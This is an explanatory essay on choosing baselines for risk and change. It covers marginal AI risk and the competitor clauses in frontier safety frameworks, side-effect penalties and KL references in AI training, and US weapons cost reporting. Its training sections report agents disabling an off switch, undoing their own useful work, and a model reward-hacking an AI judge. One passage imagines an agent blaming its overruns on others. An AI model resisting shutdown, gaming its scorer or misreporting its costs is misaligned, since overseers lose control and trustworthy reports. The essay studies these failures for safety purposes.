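*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) quantifies such comparisons. It breaks a harmful scenario into steps and uses historical rates, past incidents and expert opinion to estimate the chance of each step without language models. It then estimates how much language models would change the result. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, can't happen without AI, so its added risk equals its total risk.

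*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because the same percentage rise adds many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

### Four baselines

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Closest general term |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Everything the model adds to what people could do without AI | Counterfactual baseline |
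| The world as it was in 2023 | The change since a fixed date | Original baseline |
| The company's own previous model | The change since its last release | Current state, for one company |
| A competitor's model | What the model adds to what is already available | Current state, for the whole market |

A 2023 baseline is only loosely comparable to an approved plan, because nobody approved the state of the world that year. The year is a practical choice, like the year from which ecologists measure changes in fish stocks.

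Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which they used, and warn that with a post-AI baseline each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

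Suppose the chance of a certain kind of catastrophic attack is 1% a year without AI. Companies A, B and C take turns releasing models, and each refuses to release a model that would add more than 0.5 percentage points to the current annual risk. Every new model adds 0.4 points.

| Release | Company | Annual risk afterwards | Added to the current risk | Added since the company's own last release | Added to a world without AI |
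|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.4% | 0.4 | – | 0.4 |
| 2 | B | 1.8% | 0.4 | – | 0.8 |
| 3 | C | 2.2% | 0.4 | – | 1.2 |
| 4 | A | 2.6% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 12 | C | 5.8% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

All twelve releases pass, but the annual risk has risen from 1% to 5.8%. This raises the chance of at least one attack in ten years from just under 10% to about 45%. If the companies had measured the added risk against a world without AI, the same limit would have stopped them at the second release. A looser limit of two points would have stopped them at the sixth.

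Company A would also have noticed a problem at its second release if it had compared the risk with the level after its first, because B and C had raised the risk in between. This comparison wouldn't help if one company released all twelve models, since its own last release would also be the latest on the market. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a baseline of existing AI might include the company's own systems or only its competitors'.

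A percentage limit on each increase allows risk to grow exponentially. If each release could raise the current risk by 20%, twelve releases could take it from 1% to 8.9%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth for this reason and rejects judging an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, only against the developer's previous model. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, so the developer can't reverse the added risk by withdrawing the model.

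The Frontier Model Forum calls this accumulation "risk creep". Its report also gives reasons a company might not want a fixed baseline. A developer that kept to the standards of 2023 could fall behind less careful competitors, and the threats it faces may change for reasons unrelated to AI. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. They don't ask every developer to adopt a pre-AI baseline.

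### When a capability is already available

A good argument for a post-AI baseline is that a company prevents little by withholding dangerous instructions that anyone can already get from a downloadable model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats the added risk of an open-weight model as minimal when the model only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere. It reserves the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models. However, it notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such alternatives, so a developer may have little evidence that its model adds nothing new.

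The argument is most convincing for deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one suitable model. But even then, Williams and colleagues say, it holds only if the attacker knows about the competitor's unsafe model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both models together. They doubt the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely. An attacker might know only the famous model, or lack the skill to run an open one, and two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone.

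The argument fails for accidents that happen more often as a model gains users. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations, and a safeguard cuts this to once in a million. If a company whose chatbot has 100 million conversations a week drops the safeguard, the number of dangerous answers rises from 100 to 1,000 a week. A competitor's chatbot that gives dangerous advice just as often doesn't lower that number. Williams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to mental health harms and to models that assist suicide attempts.

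It is also weak for loss of control. If one unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two independent models escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or strategies, which would make having two worse still.

Even an accurate estimate of marginal risk can mislead when several developers could cause the same catastrophe. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply disputes this with an example in which each of three developers has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of aligning it well enough by then, and whichever succeeds first decides the outcome.

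In this example, the chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.992 × 0.9, or about 89%. If one developer withdrew, it would be 0.96 × 0.9, or about 86%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore about three percentage points, or about 1/31 of the total, and each could truthfully report that its own contribution was small. The three marginal risks add up to less than nine points, though the developers could remove all 89 by stopping together.

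Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have developed the cancer even without its asbestos. Some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable, and an AI company that weakened its safeguards because others had weaker ones might also be held liable.

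### How competitors entered the safety frameworks

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models:

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: might loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | October 2024: might lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
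| OpenAI | 2023: no such clause | April 2025: may adjust safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: no such clause | February 2025: adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols. September 2025: drops that line but may adjust security if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025: asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | – |
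| Microsoft | February 2025: considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | – |
| Amazon | February 2025: considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools | – |

Because Meta's wording requires a model to uniquely enable an attack, two models that could each enable the same attack might both stay below the threshold. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test. The raters in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objected that Microsoft's approach makes its assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk.

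OpenAI's clause drew criticism when the company introduced it (Fortune, 2025), but it does set conditions. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

To use such a clause responsibly, a company must establish three things:

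1. The competitor's model has passed the relevant capability threshold.
2. The competitor lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Williams and colleagues think all three are difficult to establish. A company may have trouble measuring even its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated. It also can't see all of the competitor's safeguards, and competitive pressure gives it a reason to underestimate them. Overestimating the competitor's model or underestimating its safeguards can lead the company to lower its own protections without justification.

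Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could erode even if every assessment were accurate. In a "race to the bottom", one careless developer sets the baseline and the others quickly lower their safeguards to keep up. In the "boiling frog" pattern, many companies make small reductions, each justified on its own, and nobody notices the total. Someone would need a standard for the total to notice it, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds open problems at each step of risk planning, including setting criteria for acceptable risk.

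OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits how far its safeguards can fall, but that limit depends on the other developer's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's suggestion that companies commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current baseline has the same weakness, because the commitment becomes less strict if the industry's standards fall.

No source cited here documents a company lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. Williams and colleagues infer the danger from the clauses' wording and from incentives, and the clauses' effect on actual decisions is unknown.

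### The frameworks in 2026

The current texts combine several baselines. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, differ on each of these points:

| Company | Baseline for a dangerous capability | Use of other developers' models | When a new model needs assessment |
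|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons | May support a decision to proceed, under extra conditions | A new public risk analysis when a model is significantly more capable than all those already analysed |
| Google | A world without generative AI, for misuse | May count when judging remaining misuse risk and security | A full assessment when capability has changed materially since the last version that received one |
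| OpenAI | The tools available in 2021, for helping novices create known biological or chemical threats | May justify adjusted safeguards, under the separate *Preparedness Framework* | Evaluations before deployment of every model the framework covers |

Anthropic's 2023 baseline already includes some help from chatbots, while OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so the same model could add more risk by OpenAI's measure. OpenAI's governance framework explains how the company meets legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) says that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach. The 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* contains the competitor clause.

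Anthropic changed its policy most. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable absolute level, whatever other developers did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this has not yet happened. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had raised an objection to such reasoning in 2024: if companies take account of the risks they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

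The new policy puts some limits on this argument. If Anthropic considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

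Comparison with competitors can also raise standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it commits to matching or exceeding their overall protection and delaying development until it does.

Google's framework comes closest to separating types of harm. When Google judges whether safeguards have made misuse risk acceptable, it may consider other public models and their safeguards. The framework does not list this factor for deployment safeguards against misalignment or against models that automate AI research. This difference fits the argument that an unsafe competitor is a better excuse for accepting misuse risk than for accepting the risk of losing control. Google does allow comparison with similar models for both kinds of risk when it decides how well to protect a model against theft.

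### Comparing with the last model fully assessed

Google's rule for updated models prevents one way that small gains can add up without a full assessment. Suppose a model needs a full assessment once it gains ten points on a capability test, and each new version gains three. If each version were compared with the one just before it, none would ever need a full assessment. Google's rule instead compares each version with the last one that Google fully assessed, so the fourth would need a full assessment because it is 12 points ahead.

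After a full assessment, the new version becomes the reference, and later changes are counted from there. This resembles rebaselining, but the reset follows a review that compares the model with a fixed capability threshold. For misuse, that threshold assumes a world without generative AI. Google uses the comparison with a recent model to decide when to look closely, and the older baseline to help decide what counts as dangerous. The rule still depends on judgement, because Google requires a full assessment only if it also believes the new capability could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

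Anthropic's rule is similar, except that the reference changes whenever the company publishes a relevant risk analysis. A short analysis in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, is enough, so the reference may change more often.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU AI Act, leaves the choice of baseline partly open. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 appears to allow companies to consider open models when deciding how securely to protect their own. They found it less clear whether a company may use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against harmful behaviour. An example framework based on the code, written by the evaluation group METR (2025), includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models", which suggests that the code also gives comparisons with a reference model some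 role.

The policies are themselves plans that companies keep amending. Anthropic has issued eight updates since September 2023, and its rule is to record how each version differs from the one before, which is a step comparison. It also keeps earlier versions online, so anyone can compare the latest with the first. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The largest departure from that commitment came in a single, openly announced rewrite in February 2026, so comparing that version with the previous one was enough to reveal it.

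## Baselines used in training AI: the starting state, inaction and a reference model

Developers also have to choose a baseline when they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and some methods subtract a penalty for too much change. The penalty depends on how much an agent has changed its environment or, for a language model, how much training has changed the model.

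### A penalty for side effects

Suppose an agent earns a reward for carrying a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The agent has no reason to walk around the vase unless breaking it lowers the reward. Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, so researchers have looked for a general penalty for side effects, which are disruptions that the task doesn't require.

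Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β × *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the reward for the task when the agent takes action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ. The next state is *s*ₜ₊₁, the baseline state is *s*′ₜ₊₁, and *d* measures the deviation between them. The weight β scales the penalty for deviation. With a suitable weight, an agent making an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it won't break a vase to save a few seconds.

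A simple deviation measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. Its weakness is that any irreversible change earns the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how many options the agent has closed off:

*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0)

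*R*(*x*; *y*) is 1 if the agent is already at *y*, lower if getting there from *x* takes many steps, and 0 if the agent cannot get there. Each broken vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty grows with the damage.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) use a broader measure called attainable utility. They give the agent a set of other reward functions and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them. The functions can be random. In one of their tests, five were enough to prevent the side effect.

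### Three baselines and their failures

The choice of baseline state is separate from the choice of deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

| Baseline | State used for comparison at time *t* | Closest general term | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, *s*₀ | The environment when the agent began | Original baseline | Interference: the agent prevents changes it did not cause |
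| Inaction, *s*ₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The environment as it would be now if the agent had never acted | Counterfactual baseline | Offsetting: the agent undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction, *s*ₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The environment as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action | Current state, updated for changes that would have happened anyway | The agent can ignore delayed effects |

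They tested the baselines in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares, and scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

In the Sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly whether or not it moves the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because once the sushi is eaten, every state that contains it is out of reach, and the agent is penalised for this loss even though it didn't cause it. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with this baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With either inaction baseline, the scores were close to 1, because the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

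In the Vase environment, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The starting state works well as a baseline here because the vase was intact at the start. Under the inaction baseline, however, an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the run, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Suppose the agent loses one point per step for this deviation and 15 steps remain. It would lose 15 points by leaving the vase safe, so it does better to take the vase off, collect the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Relative reachability with discounting, which gives less weight to states that take longer to reach, scored 0 for this reason.

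The agent did not offset its actions under the inaction baseline when the measure counted only irreversible losses. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so the measure did not penalize it and the agent had nothing to offset.

Turner and colleagues introduced stepwise inaction to remove the incentive to offset. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase, at the step when it moves it. At the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase safe, so there is no further penalty. Every deviation measure that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline did well in both the Sushi and Vase environments.

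Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in five tests of their own. The agent passed all five with their full method, which uses stepwise inaction. When they changed only the baseline, the agent failed the offsetting test with inaction and the interference test with the starting state. With the starting state, it also failed a test of whether it would disable its off switch, although Krakovna and colleagues found that agents using their penalties with this baseline did not disable the switch. Results from such small environments can depend on details of the implementation.

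### Delayed effects

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a tall building. One step later, the vase is falling whether or not the agent acts, so the breakage never counts against the agent. To catch such delayed effects, researchers simulate the future both from the state after the action and from the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The agent remains inactive in both simulations, which are called *inaction rollouts*.

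Turner and colleagues show how much this matters for an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately looks almost the same as waiting. With their usual settings, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 without a simulation and 250 if the agent compares staying on with being shut down. Their version without simulations disabled the switch.

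Even with simulation, an agent can have no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens a front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this when the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized then. Once the door is open, however, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the broken vase becomes part of the baseline. The agent has already been penalized for the vase and gains nothing by closing the door. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the door would never have been opened, so the agent still has a reason to close it.

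For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends measuring from the start of the run. It also replaces inaction with a more general "baseline policy", a default course of action that need not be safe or effective. This policy is meant to filter out changes that would have happened without the agent. In the Sushi environment, an agent rewarded for keeping future tasks possible interfered once per run without this filter and never with it. In a version of the method that can handle larger environments, the filter reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per run.

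Measuring from the starting state also brings back the incentive to break the rescued vase. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why offsetting is good for the door but bad for the vase. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, while keeping the vase intact was the purpose of the rescue, and a baseline state alone does not distinguish the two.

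One remedy is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays completed. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real harm, that some tasks have no clear finished state, and that continuing rewards give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. They suggest identifying which changes result from reaching the goal and letting the agent undo only the others.

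### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues' most basic objection is that inaction is not always safe. If an agent driving on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash. Stepwise inaction is especially unsuitable because it assumes at every step that the agent might let go of the wheel. Inaction from the start has the same problem if the agent took over while the car was moving. Krakovna and colleagues had noted a related flaw in 2018. If the default at every bend is a crash, the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a safer default, but a default like this has to be designed for each task.

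Inaction also makes a poor baseline when small actions have large, unpredictable effects. If an agent's movements eventually alter the weather, almost anything it does will lead to a different state than inaction would have. A heavy penalty for departing from the baseline then stops the agent from acting at all, while a light one may fail to prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues warn that someone who lowers the penalty in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to an unsafe one.

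The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is bad. In one of their examples, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly says that the baseline in this literature is a reference for measuring impact, not for judging performance.

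Recent work has changed other parts of the method more than the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps stepwise inaction and penalises only negative effects. It uses this baseline partly because inaction is never penalised, but the same property makes the baseline unsafe on a motorway. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but adjusts the penalty's weight during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This addresses the difficulty of choosing a weight in advance.

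### Why small steps still count

Stepwise inaction resembles an approver's step comparison because both reset the baseline at every step. Unlike an approver with a step limit, a trained agent is penalised for every change, however small, and tries to maximise its total reward over the whole run.

Suppose the database agent loses one point for every $1,000 it adds to the cost. It loses about 0.9 points for the first of its eight 9% rises and 1.6 for the last, for a total of 9.9. It would lose the same total for a single rise from $10,000 to $19,900, so it gains nothing by splitting the rise. If the measure counts changes in both directions, the agent also loses points for changes that cancel out, such as repeatedly adding and removing a backup tool.

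But an agent will accept a penalty if the reward is high enough. If each rise earned the agent two points, it would request all eight. The total could keep growing as long as the reward for each further rise exceeded the penalty.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could also prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback. This could make good use of human attention, but with a stepwise baseline it would have the same weakness as a step limit, missing small changes that add up to a large one, unless the system also kept a running total.

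### Two references in language model training

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a step comparison and a baseline comparison together. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, gives the formulas for a common method called GRPO. Its basic objective is the average over responses *y* of:

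min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*), where ρ = π(*y*) / πₗ(*y*)

π(*y*) is the probability that the model now gives to response *y*, and πₗ(*y*) is the probability under the last version, which wrote the response. *A* is positive if the response scored above the average for its group and negative if it scored below. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the model gets no further credit for a good response once it has become 1.2 times as likely as before.

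The baseline then moves to the newest version. Suppose a response begins with a probability of 1%, and each round multiplies it by 1.2. After 25 rounds, its probability is about 95%, although no round exceeded the limit. As with any limit on step size, the total change depends on the number of steps. Clipping is also looser than a true limit, because it removes the incentive to go further without forbidding it.

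A separate penalty compares the model with a fixed reference:

Objective = clipped objective − β × KL(π ‖ πᵣ)

KL(π ‖ πᵣ) = sum over *y* of π(*y*) × log(π(*y*) / πᵣ(*y*))

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the reference πᵣ is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the KL penalty, a model may exploit errors in the system that scores it. If that system learned from the starting model's responses, its ratings are most reliable for similar responses.

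Adding up the KL divergence of each training step can understate how far a model has moved from its starting point, because KL divergence is not an ordinary distance. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its probabilities move from 50–50 to 75–25 and then to 90–10. Using natural logarithms, the two steps measure 0.13 and 0.07, which sum to 0.20, but the final model's divergence from the original is 0.37. Keeping the sum of the steps below a limit therefore does not guarantee that the model's divergence from its starting point is also below that limit.

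Some methods use the KL penalty to keep the model close to a recent version of itself. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) did this in experiments that trained models from scratch, where there was no earlier model worth preserving. Without a KL penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. Comparing the model with a recent version can thus help keep training stable.

### Resetting or dropping the reference

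A fixed reference can hold back a long training run. In NVIDIA's work on a small reasoning model, the KL penalty increasingly dominated the objective, and updates shrank. The team responded with a "hard reset", replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model and clearing the optimiser's stored information about earlier updates. It did this mainly when test scores fell sharply or stopped improving. In one case, extending the first run caused a sudden drop in scores on programming problems, while a reset let training continue with rising scores. The finished model beat its starting point by 14.7% on mathematics and 13.9% on coding, but the team also changed the data, rewards and other settings during training, so these gains can't be attributed to the resets alone.

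This is rebaselining. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out its effect. When the penalty applies directly to the reward *R*, the best possible model is:

π(*y*) ∝ πᵣ(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*) / β)

If training reaches this optimum and then makes it the new reference, the next stage multiplies by the same exponential again. After *k* stages, the result is the same as a single stage with a penalty weight of β/*k* against the original model, even though every stage used a weight of β. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, and β is 1. The higher-reward answer's probability rises to 73% after one stage, 88% after two and over 99% after five.

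In experiments on summarising Reddit posts, resets worked better than a weaker penalty without resets, although by this calculation the two should work equally well. Ackermann and colleagues used a separate, stronger scoring model as the standard of true quality and reset the reference model every 200 steps. For one model with a billion parameters, resets raised the share of summaries judged better than a human-written reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1%. Results improved in two of the other three models and were nearly unchanged in the third. The researchers think training for longer between resets led the models to solutions where small changes had less effect on the score and where the scoring was more accurate. On a second dataset, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference model for one model and worse for two.

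Other developers have dropped the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when β is zero, the objective makes no reference to the base model, which can lead the model to forget earlier abilities. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo removed the penalty for tasks that a fixed rule can check, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. Their own tests on school mathematics suggest that the choice depends on how easy the scoring is to fool:

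| Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy when a rule checked answers | Accuracy when another AI model judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty against a fixed reference | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Penalty on sharp changes in the objective, with no reference model | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Dropping the reference model did no harm when the check was reliable, but with an AI judge, the model being trained learned to produce responses the judge scored highly and lost almost all its accuracy. In a similar run with a smaller model, the responses filled up with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. The method in the last row did best in both columns without measuring distance from the original, so staying close to a baseline is not the only defence.

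Holding a model to a fixed standard can also limit its reward. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer, which people can read to monitor the model. They prove that rewarding only correct answers allows this language to drift without limit from ordinary human language, and that for any cap on drift, a looser cap would allow a higher reward.

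The second result doesn't show that useful models must become unreadable. Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift includes changes in the answers as well as the reasoning, so a model that becomes more certain of the right answer counts as having drifted. They also don't establish how much a given cap would reduce reward, and for some tasks the reduction may be small.

### Separating the agent's changes from the world's

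The Sushi result shows a flaw in the simplest form of baseline comparison for plans. Suppose the hosting company raises its prices, so the original database plan, unchanged, would now cost $11,500. The agent then requests an amendment that brings the cost to $12,000. The plan is now 20% over the original $10,000, but the agent is responsible for only $500 of the increase. If the approver blamed the agent for the full $2,000, the agent might cut the backups to make up the difference, much as the agent in the gridworld took away someone's lunch.

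When comparing a plan with the original baseline, the approver should therefore not count changes in the world as departures by the agent. The approver can keep the original plan as the baseline and work out what it would cost under present conditions. The amended plan is 4.3% over that cost of $11,500. The full 20% still matters in deciding whether the project is worth its price, so the approver should record both figures.

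This approach uses the original plan as the default instead of inaction, which makes it safer when a half-finished migration would leave the database offline. The approved plan also includes the purpose of the work, so a successfully moved database does not count as a deviation and the AI has no incentive to offset the move.

Deciding which changes came from outside is still difficult. An agent seeking a larger budget has a reason to blame its own overruns on the hosting company, so the approver needs evidence from another source, such as the company's published prices.

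## Laws and regulations that specify the comparison

Some laws specify which version of a project officials must compare a change with, and a few also limit who may replace that version. In 2006 the US Congress changed the comparison for weapons programmes, after auditors had shown how much cost growth the old one did not capture. Weapons costs therefore come close to a before-and-after record of the change. Rules on wildlife, medical devices, nuclear plants and public contracts handle the same problem differently.

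### Weapons costs before 2006

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Defense Department to report to Congress when the unit cost of a major weapons programme rises by more than a set percentage. Unit cost is the total cost divided by the number of items bought, such as aircraft. The original act set the percentage at 15%. If the rise exceeded 25%, the department also had to certify, among other things, that the programme was essential to national security.

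The reference for these percentages has changed twice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*. At first, officials measured from the previous year's annual report or, in a programme's first year, from the report in which it first appeared. A programme's cost could have risen 14% every year, more than doubling in six years, without a notice to Congress. In 1994 Congress replaced the annual report with the programme's latest approved baseline and excluded inflation from the calculation.

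The latest baseline could also be very recent. The department could rebaseline a programme when its requirements changed, when it entered a new phase, or when its cost or schedule had exceeded set limits. Department officials approved the new baseline, and no law required them to tell Congress. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) reported that 49 of the 81 programmes on which the department reported in 2003 had been rebaselined more than once. The F/A-22 fighter was rebaselined 14 times between 1992 and April 2004, and a class of destroyers 11 times.

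For several programmes, GAO set the growth that Congress saw beside the growth since the first full baseline. All the figures exclude inflation:

| Programme | Reported: change since latest baseline | Not reported: change since first baseline |
|---|---|---|
| F/A-22 fighter | −0.33% over 4 months | +72% over 143 months |
| H-1 helicopter upgrades | −0.98% over 20 months | +102% over 87 months |
| V-22 aircraft | +6% over 20 months | +132% over 212 months |
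| Family of medium trucks | −4.67% over 7 months | +155% over 177 months |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | +4.14% over 34 months | +208% over 174 months |

Anyone reading only the reported column would have thought three of the five programmes were getting cheaper. The figures were correct, and the department gave Congress what the law required.

Rebaselining could hide even recent growth. The Stryker armoured vehicle showed a rise of 1.34% in the two months since its latest rebaselining, but its unit cost had risen 21% in a year. A battlefield communications programme showed no growth over two and a half months, but its cost had risen 73% in twelve months. Because Congress votes on budgets annually, it could have approved one year's request without learning how much the estimate had changed since the previous one.

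GAO recommended that the department add comparisons with the first full estimate, with the approved baseline (or the one before it, if the department had just rebaselined), and with the estimate in the previous year's budget request. It did not ask the department to stop rebaselining, since a new baseline shows Congress where a programme stands once it can no longer meet its old goals. The department agreed that reporting against several reference points would be more useful.

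### The second test

Congress added the original baseline to the act in January 2006. For a major weapons programme, this is normally the baseline that officials prepare before development begins. The U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions* now sets two levels of breach, each with two tests:

| Type of breach | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | At least 15% | At least 30% |
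| Critical | At least 25% | At least 50% |

Failing either test is enough. Suppose a fighter has an original unit cost of $100 million, and the cost rises by 14% before each rebaselining:

| Round | Unit cost | Over the latest baseline | Over the original baseline | Breach under the 2006 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $114.0 million | 14% | 14% | None |
| 2 | $130.0 million | 14% | Just under 30% | None |
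| 3 | $148.2 million | 14% | 48% | Significant |
| 4 | $168.9 million | 14% | 69% | Critical |

The old test never detects a breach, however many rounds there are, while the new one detects a significant breach in the third round and a critical one in the fourth.

The amendment immediately increased the number of reported breaches. According to GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), the department recorded 17 breaches in its reports for 2005, the first under the new rule, 13 of them against an original baseline. The Congressional Research Service reports that the amendment moved 11 programmes with no breach under the old rule into the "significant" category. Congress was seeing growth that had built up over several baselines rather than a sudden rise in costs.

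### Who may replace the original baseline

The programmes with the most growth were the first to benefit from a reset. If a programme's unit cost was already more than 50% above its original baseline when the amendment took effect, the law treated its current baseline as the original from then on. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reported that the F-22A (the renamed F/A-22) and the Global Hawk drone were both more than 50% above their first estimates, but that this provision kept them from failing the new test. The Global Hawk was still in breach because its cost had also risen more than 25% over its current baseline. All five programmes in the table of reported and unreported growth would have qualified for the reset if their costs had stayed near their 2003 levels.

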